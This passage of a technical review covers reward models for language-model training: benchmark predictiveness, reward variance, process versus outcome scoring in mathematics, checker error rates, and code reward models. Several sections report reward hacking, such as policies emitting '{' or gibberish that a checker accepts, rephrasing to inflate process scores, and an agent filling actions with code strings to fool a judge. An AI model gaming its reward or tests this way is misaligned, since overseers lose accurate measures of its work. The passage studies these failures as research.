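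| Reward models | How many | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own family, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but weak scorers | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Trained on other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The benchmark identified the three weak scorers, some of which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on flipped labels. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO against it improved the policy by only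 0.4 points. Across the 14 reward models that weren't weak scorers, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7, mostly because the Llama-based models scored high but gave poor PPO results.

Tulu 3 and Llama 8B Instruct both derive from the same base model, so even fairly closely related models proved a poor match. Malik and colleagues don't establish why, but the gap remained when they repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own on the policy's model family, instead of downloading the finished model. That removes much of the saving from reusing a reward model, although the labels, which cost the most, can still be shared.

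Other comparisons have also found benchmarks unreliable for high-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar results on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

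Researchers have tried to build tests that better predict training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking mistake by how much it would harm training, since some mistakes are harmless or even helpful. The weighted score usually tracked the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track both best-of-n and PPO results much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

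### Accuracy on whose responses?

Benchmarks usually test a reward model on other language models' responses, but during policy training it scores the policy's own. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy can differ between the two. They trained five reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating the scores of a larger, strong reward model as correct. The training pairs came from the policy itself for some prompts and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses, for the rest. The table shows three of the five reward models.

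| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the last row would score 13 points higher than the one in the first row on a benchmark made of other models' responses, but it scored 7 points lower on the responses it had to score at the start of training. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

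Wen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. When they rebuilt their test set with responses from the starting policy, the rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, within the margin of error, and the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The results probably differ because the two studies trained their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues used flipped labels, which make a reward model worse on responses from any source, so any reasonable test set ranks such models similarly. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of response, and each did best on the kind it was trained on.

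### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues' main result concerns *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a policy update also depends on the gaps between them.

For example, a policy might write four responses, A to D, equally often, with true qualities of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. One reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another ranks B below both C and D, so it gets only four of the six pairs right, but it scores A well above the others.

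| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | | |
| Accurate reward model | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| Less accurate reward model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.065 |

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each response, which sets its probability through the usual softmax. Training changes the number for response i in proportion to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is the response's probability, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score. A unit change in that number changes average true quality by pᵢ(qᵢ − q̄). Quality therefore starts to rise at the rate

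Σ pᵢ² · (qᵢ − q̄) · (rᵢ − r̄)

The rate is 0.0021 for the accurate reward model and 0.0119 for the less accurate one, so the language model initially learns 5.6 times as fast with the less accurate one. The order of B, C and D matters little here because most of the gain comes from writing A more often.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. This holds even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. They also prove that a reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely responses but nearly identical rewards to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

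To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. The resulting scorer was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy significantly more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's pairs correctly. Even the unmodified gold model improved the policy more slowly at first than one of the proxies did. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, and averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Accuracy alone, measured on other models' responses, had a correlation of −0.51. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this last correlation is negative only because they included the artificial scorer, and they compared only a handful of scorers.

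High variance does not guarantee a higher gold score either. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise correspondingly. The proxies' early advantage can also disappear in longer runs, as the gold score levels off or falls. Policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached a given gold score with less KL divergence.

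The results can also depend on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which removes the accurate model's disadvantage in the four-response example and makes training with it about twice as fast as with the other model. Razin and colleagues still report that their conclusions apply to GRPO, perhaps because the division also magnifies small errors in real scores.

### Testing a fixed judge while the policy trains

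A more direct test is to record the true quality of the policy's responses during training and compare it with the reward model's scores. This is easy in mathematics, where every response can be checked against an answer key. In the 100-step run with their frozen judge, Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 responses this way but did not use the results to train the policy.

The judge answers a multiple-choice question about whether a solution's final answer is correct, and returns a probability without writing any text. To cancel any preference for the first option, Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the averaged probability p with

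r = σ( 1.036 · log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556 )

so a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

Over the whole run, the judge's calibration error on the policy's responses was 7.4 points. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, so the policy was not exploiting the judge. A comparison judge that used the same underlying language model's ordinary next-word probabilities had an error of 14.1 points. A policy trained on random rewards gained only 0.65 points on the MATH500 test, against 4.65 with the calibrated judge, so not just any reward would have worked.

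Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policies trained with the two judges scored 76.8% and 75.5%, but each was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that calibration error predicts little. One reason is that in 57% of the groups of eight responses, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge in those groups. When exactly one answer in a group was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the comparison judge 52%.

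Two benchmarks ranked this judge and Skywork-Reward-V2 in opposite orders. Skywork scored higher on RewardBench 2, but the judge was more accurate (73.5% to 66.8%) on a set of single answers sampled from other models, some right and some wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained no policy against Skywork, so nobody knows which ranking would have predicted training results.

The constants fitted to mathematics transferred reasonably well to general knowledge and instruction-following questions, but not to code, where the calibration error was 14.2 points. Refitting them on 100 labelled code answers reduced the error to 9.0 points. A hundred labels is few compared with the tens of thousands of comparisons in a typical preference dataset, so a developer could repeat this check several times in a run, provided that someone can reliably tell which of the policy's answers are right.

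## Mathematics: scoring answers and scoring steps

In mathematics, a program can usually check a solution's final answer against an answer key, so labels for an outcome reward model are almost free. This does not check whether the earlier steps are sound, and labels for those steps cost much more.

### One solution scored both ways

If an outcome reward model assigns probability p to a solution being correct, its training loss is −log p when the answer is right (label 1) and −log(1 − p) when the answer is wrong (label 0). A process reward model applies the same loss to each step.

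In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of scoring on a question from a Hungarian school-leaving exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term must then be 0, so the common difference d is −3 and the 13th term is −18. One of their language model's solutions went wrong in step 2, where it gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, and its final answer was −8.

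| | Solution ending in −18 | Solution ending in −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model, whole solution | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Process reward model, step 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Step 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Step 6 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Step giving the 13th term | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Math-Shepherd scores a whole solution by its lowest step score. By that measure, the process reward model picks the right answer, while the outcome reward model picks the wrong one. In the solution ending in −18, step 2 as printed gives a sum of 108 + 30d, which is also wrong, yet the step scored 0.85. Either the process reward model missed the error or the line was miscopied in the paper.

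If the second solution were training data, its outcome label would be a single 0, and the network would have to infer which of the nine steps caused the failure. Its process labels would be 1 for step 1 and 0 for step 2.

### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative. The labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels. After removing quality-control items and unfinished work, it trained on about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

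A reward model learns little from most solutions with obvious mistakes. The team therefore sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model rated highest. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues then tested the reward models on recent exams, some in subjects outside the training data. The same generator wrote 100 solutions to each question. Majority voting took the most common answer, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest.

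| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The overall figures hide the fact that the outcome reward model beat voting only on the AMC, which, as a mathematics competition, was the exam most like its training data. On the 150 AP questions it was right about 72% of the time, against 77% for voting, so a developer would have done better just using voting. The process reward model was right on 84% of the same questions, although it had learned from about a tenth as many solutions.

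This is good evidence that step labels help a fixed reward model score solutions to unfamiliar problems. Whether they help with unfamiliar responses remains untested, because the same generator produced both the training and exam solutions, and the team did no reinforcement learning.

### Step labels from repeated completions

Math-Shepherd replaced the labellers with a language model, called the completer, which continues the solution eight times from each step. A step's hard label is 1 if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, and its soft label is the fraction that do. Math-Shepherd used the hard labels for training.

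A solution of K steps needs 8K extra generations, or 8(K − 1) if the last step already contains the answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), solutions by a dozen models average about five steps for grade-school problems from GSM8K, six or seven for MATH, and up to nine for Olympiad problems. That means about 40 extra generations per solution for the grade-school problems and up to about 70 for the Olympiad problems. At those lengths, the Math-Shepherd team's 440,000 or so solutions would have needed around 21 million extra generations.

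Continuations from later steps are shorter. If all steps are equally long, the continuations after step i contain K − i steps each, and the extra text amounts to

8 × K(K − 1)/2 steps, or 4(K − 1) times the length of the solution

This is 20 times the solution's length for a six-step solution and 396 times for a hundred-step one. The total grows with the square of the solution's length, so the method suits short solutions to school problems much better than the long reasoning that current models write.

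The labels are also noisy. Math-Shepherd reports that 86% of the hard labels were correct in a manual check of 160 GSM8K steps, using a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations. More continuations made the labels worse, because a completer can recover from a mistake. If it recovers 10% of the time, a wrong step has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of getting a positive label with eight continuations. Hard problems cause the opposite error. If the completer solves a problem only 10% of the time from a correct step, that step has a 43% chance of getting a negative label with eight continuations.

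The resulting reward model still worked as a fixed scorer in reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. But the scorer became less useful as the policy improved. The team sampled 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems before and after training, and compared three ways of choosing an answer:

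| Way of choosing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Process reward model | 37.3% | 41.1% |

Both reward models started ahead of voting but ended about one point behind it. That gap is only five or six problems, so the safe conclusion is that the reward models lost their advantage. The team suspects that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy.

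### Harder problems, or worse labels?

ProcessBench measures step scoring directly, using 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, if any. A scorer's F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0. The table includes a later model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

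| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini with instructions | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

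Every scorer does worse on harder problems, including the two general-purpose models, which weren't trained for this task, so some of the decline comes from the problems being harder. The decline is far steeper for Skywork-PRM, which beats the PRM800K model on GSM8K but gets less than half that model's score on the Olympiad sets.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that something other than the scorer's narrow training data caused this failure. They labelled the steps in the same 860,000 samples in two ways, with repeated completions and with a 72-billion-parameter language model as judge. They also trained a model on PRM800K.

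| Source of labels | Samples | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same problems and solutions. Changing only the labels raised the Omni-MATH score from 19.8 to 36.1, so wrong labels cause much of what looks like poor generalisation. The human labels transferred best, even though there were less than a third as many and they covered only MATH problems.

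Zhang and colleagues got better labels cheaply by keeping only solutions where the completions and the judge's labels pointed to the same first error. About 40% of the solutions remained, and training on them worked as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. The released models were trained on a larger set filtered the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model averages 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter model averages 78.3.

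The three sources rank in the opposite order in the last column of the table, which gives the accuracy of the answer chosen from eight solutions. None of the three models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. This test counts only whether the answer is right, but in ProcessBench the experts found reasoning errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A scorer that correctly marks these solutions down can lose points. Even the released models add little on this test. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.6%, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size.

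### A process reward model that keeps learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), or PRIME, avoids step labels. Its process reward model is a language model that scores each token with the same log-ratio as DPO. Training adds up the rewards over a solution, puts the total through σ, and fits the result to the label for the final answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains that an outcome reward model in this form is automatically a process reward model. If three steps contribute +1.0, +0.5 and −2.5, the total is −1.0, the predicted chance of a right answer is 27%, and the third step accounts for the low score.

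Since a checker can label every new response, the reward model can train on the policy's latest solutions throughout the run without annotators. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that PRIME's process reward model lost accuracy as training went on when it was kept fixed. When the reward model was updated, the policy improved by 15.1% on average over the supervised model it started from. PRIME also rewards correct final answers directly, so that gain can't all be attributed to the process scores.

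The comparison supports the complaint about fixed scorers, with two reservations. First, PRIME updates its reward model using an answer key, so it shows that updating works where a learned scorer is least needed. Updating without a key is harder, and a later section covers it. Second, PRIME's step scores are only loosely determined, because many different sets of step scores add up to the same total. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for a whole solution, while the policy learns from scores for parts of it. Two models of this type averaged only about 31 on ProcessBench, no better than Math-Shepherd.

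### Why DeepSeek avoided learned scorers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, about 5.3 million in total. Rules checked each response's answer and format. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using outcome or process reward models on reasoning tasks. The team had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes a lot of compute, and retraining also complicates the training pipeline. The first version of the paper, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), also objected to process reward models because, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

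The point about compute applies more strongly to DeepSeek than to most developers, because its reward models for helpfulness and safety have the same architecture as R1. Retraining one takes much more compute than retraining a model with 8 billion parameters. The team used these models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

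Other groups have found the same weakness in process reward models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Agrawal in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K when it was trained with a process reward model's score as its outcome reward. In another study they cite, 43% of a policy's gain in process reward disappeared when its responses were rephrased, so the policy had learned wording that raised its score.

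*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up step scores makes the problem worse, because errors accumulate and the policy can exploit any step whose score is wrongly high. For example, ten harmless steps scored at 0.9 each total 9.0, while a tidy four-step solution scored at 0.95 per step totals 3.8.

Limiting the process reward model's role can help prevent hacking. Agrawal's study found none when training used the model only for problems on which every response had failed. Researchers still train against frozen process reward models. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without further fine-tuning, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

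### How often checkers are wrong

DeepSeek's choice makes sense only if rules score answers well. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular answer-matching programs on responses from a strong open model, using GPT-4o's judgments as the ground truth. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct over 99% of the time. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, 22% on the hardest mathematics set, and over 40% in general science. A typical wrong rejection is "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". Wrong rejections became more common as the models being checked got stronger.

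*TinyV* (2025) finds that differences in language are the main reason checkers reject correct answers, especially when an answer contains ordinary words. Gupta and Joshi report that, of 226,000 responses a rule-based checker rejected in that study, 38.5% were correct. They also report an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. A library setting can therefore cause a developer to lose a large part of the training signal.

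Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for the damage. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

On a set of 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Its J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J was 0.50, and a policy should learn from it a little over half as fast as from the rule-based checker.

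Random errors mostly slow learning down. In an experiment by Lv, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen policy's final accuracy on those 500 problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The Qwen result needs caution because completely random rewards have raised a related Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points. Errors that a policy can trigger are far more harmful. When Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for simple arithmetic tasks to accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker.

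Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones, and a model can recover some of the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model re-examine every answer the rules rejected. The policy's average score on six tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the same small model on labelled verdicts. Its recall on the rejected answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, making it a better checker on static tests. After about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The reward rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed, and even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. The fixed, specialised checker failed on responses unlike its training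 data, even though it was given the correct answers.

Another fixed checker, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, also got through training without being exploited. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. The untuned model was not exploited in its run either, but in a separate test it accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, so the policy may not have discovered that such answers work. If one policy fails to exploit a checker, that is weak evidence that the checker is safe to use with a stronger policy.

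### Proofs in ordinary language

The Hungarian exam question also required a proof that the first 13 terms add up to 0. An answer key is no use for marking that part, because the question already states the result.

One option is to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference. This removes errors in checking the proof but not in translating it. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person or a model still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem.

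*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce training labels for a process reward model that reads ordinary mathematical prose. It pairs each step of a written proof with a line of Lean. If every line passes, every step gets a positive label. One failed proof uses n = 1 where it needs a number larger than an arbitrary N. Lean rejects the step meant to justify this choice, so that step gets a negative label.

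The labels can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Another proof uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The Lean line cited the library's version of this fact in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so a sound step got the label "theorem misapplication". A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to give low scores to sound steps that are awkward to translate into Lean.

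*LeanPRM* also marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench's experts counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. At three successive checkpoints, the reward model flagged an error too early, according to ProcessBench's labels, in 158, 236 and 379 solutions. The paper suggests that the stricter convention explains most of this disagreement, but nobody has yet checked how many of the early flags mark real gaps in the proof.

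## Code: learned scorers where tests are missing or weak

Developers train reward models for code because tests are often missing, unreliable or slow. Where unit tests exist, a developer can run a program against them to see whether it works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation wherever a compiler or tests are available, though it notes that the feedback is often sparse.

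*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that test-based training needs self-contained programs, while most real code depends on other files and libraries. Tests of behaviour also don't measure readability, and often don't reveal whether code is secure.

Existing tests can miss faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. In 22.4% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 could write a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 57.8%. Tests also reject correct patches when they check details that aren't in the bug report.

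A reward model saves the most time when tests would otherwise have to be written first. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed two ways of choosing among eight programs for each of 467 contest problems. Generating tests took 979 seconds and running them took 517, while a reward model scored all the programs in 146. The reward model was ten times as fast as generating and running tests, but only 3.5 times as fast as running existing tests. The gap is probably wider for large projects, because each test run needs a working copy of the whole project.

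### How AceCoder turns tests into preference pairs

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a code reward model without human labels. The team took 124,006 Python questions from public datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a clear exercise with about 20 tests. Many of these tests were wrong, so the team had a stronger coding model solve each question and deleted every test its solution failed. After they also removed questions with fewer than five remaining tests, they had 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

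The filter makes the tests agree with one program, which may be wrong. If both models misread a question in the same way, the filter keeps the bad tests. Filtering the reward model's training data still raised the average benchmark score from 45.2% to 47.7% when the reward model chose among 16 programs written by Llama 3.1 8B.

Next, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each question. If s is the share of tests a program passes, two programs form a preference pair when

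s_chosen > 0.8, s_chosen − s_rejected > 0.4 and s_rejected > 0

With 16 tests, a program that passes 14 can be paired with one that passes between one and seven. Programs that pass none are excluded because the cause is often a missing package or a small syntax error. This produced 307,509 pairs from about 46,600 questions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss took 192 GPU-hours, or less than $1,000 at the rate of $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

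Under this rule, a "chosen" program can fail three of its 16 tests, so the reward model learns to prefer some wrong programs. The rule also produces training data with almost no code that fails to run, so the model has to extrapolate when it scores such code.

### Choosing programs and training on them

Zeng and colleagues first used the reward model, AceCodeRM-7B, to choose among 64 programs from each of three language models. The scores are averages over several coding benchmarks.

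| Model writing the programs | Single answer | Chosen from 64 | Perfect choice from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.8% | 38.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 49.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 78.9% |

The reward model captured 39% of the possible gain for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 11% for Qwen2.5-Coder. It may have done worst on Qwen2.5-Coder because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Unfamiliar responses can't be the reason, since Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the programs in the training pairs.

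They then used reinforcement learning to train each of three policies twice, once with the reward model and once with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with reward model | Trained with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

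The tests in the last column were also used to label the reward model's pairs, so the comparison shows roughly what a developer loses by learning a scorer instead of running the tests. The loss is clear only for the base model. Training it with the reward model raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, from 61.6% to 83.5%, but lowered its score on the harder LiveCodeBench from 28.7% to 25.7%. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, although benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it.

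Zhu and colleagues compared more scorers in longer training, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 contest problems that have reliable tests. The scorers included their own reward model, CodeScaler, which comes in three sizes, and SkyworkRM, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Liu and colleagues' general-purpose Skywork-Reward-V2. The policy averaged 25.0% on four benchmarks before training and 37.0% after training with tests.

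| Reward model | Score when choosing among 8 programs | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2% | 38.6% |

SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM were better than both small CodeScaler models at selecting programs, but gave worse results than either when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer who chose a reward model by its selection score could easily pick a poor one for training.

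Part of CodeScaler's advantage comes from how the team used it. Before scoring, a program extracted the code from each response and checked its syntax. Invalid code earned a reward of zero, and a smooth transformation kept the reward for valid code above zero. Adding these steps to SkyworkRM raised the average of the policy trained with it from 29.3% to about 32.0%, closing less than a third of the gap with CodeScaler.

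The rest must come from the reward model itself, and its training data are a plausible reason. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy with tests and kept the programs it wrote during training. They trained CodeScaler on these programs, so its data ranged from the policy's early mistakes to its output after training. CodeScaler then stayed fixed, but training with it still produced a better policy than training with tests. The lead was larger for a 14-billion-parameter policy, at 43.4% to 39.1%. The team credits CodeScaler's finer-grained scores, which can distinguish between programs that all pass or all fail the tests.

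This recipe needs good tests at the start, but the finished scorer can then be used on problems that have none. When the team added 20,000 such problems, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 39.6%, which is 14.6 points above the starting model but only one point above the policy trained on the original problems.

### What happens during training

In the run with the added problems, performance under AceCodeRM fell continuously. Under SkyworkRM, training collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and the reward dropping rapidly. In overoptimisation, the proxy reward usually keeps rising, so the SkyworkRM collapse does not fit that pattern. The steady decline under AceCodeRM fits it better, but unsuitable training settings could also lower a benchmark score.

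There is therefore little direct evidence that code reward models become less accurate during training. Getting it would require measuring a scorer's accuracy on the policy's own programs at successive checkpoints, which is easy wherever tests exist. Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on programs from a training run, and it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. But that figure pools programs from the run, so it can't show whether accuracy fell as training went on, and the programs came from the same model and problems as CodeScaler's training data.

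*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use simulated apps, documents a case of a policy fooling its scorer. The reward included a language model's verdict on the agent's actions. In search tasks, which need only one action that writes anything, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex strings of code, and the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit. The judge was not a reward model trained on code, so the case shows that code can mislead a learned scorer, but not how often this happens in ordinary code training.

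### Weak tests as a source of labels

A reward model can inherit the faults of the tests that label its data. Zhu and colleagues measured this by training a second version of CodeScaler on programs for KodCode, a set of synthetic problems with automatically generated tests. They then used each version to train a policy on another synthetic set. On Codeforces contest problems, the policy trained with the KodCode version scored 11.6%, and the one trained with the original scored 16.0%. A policy trained using the synthetic tests directly scored 13.2%. The three ranked in the same order on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. A scorer trained on well-tested data can thus improve on weak tests, but one trained on weakly tested data may be worse than using the tests directly.

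It is less clear how strict the labels should be. Zhu and colleagues also tried a looser rule, like AceCoder's, that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The resulting policy averaged 37.9%, compared with 38.6% under a strict pass-or-fail rule. But the looser rule did better on both contest sets, and its lower average comes mostly from a 4.8-point loss on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

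### Scoring software-engineering agents

An agent that fixes a bug in a real project may take a hundred turns, reading files, editing them and running commands. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read this whole record, called a trajectory, together with the final patch. The model answers YES or NO to whether the agent solved the problem, and the score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

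SWE-RM was trained on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled by running each project's tests. Of the more than 400,000 trajectories collected, about 100,000 were usable. Choosing among 32 attempts with SWE-RM raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one Qwen3-Coder model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a larger one.

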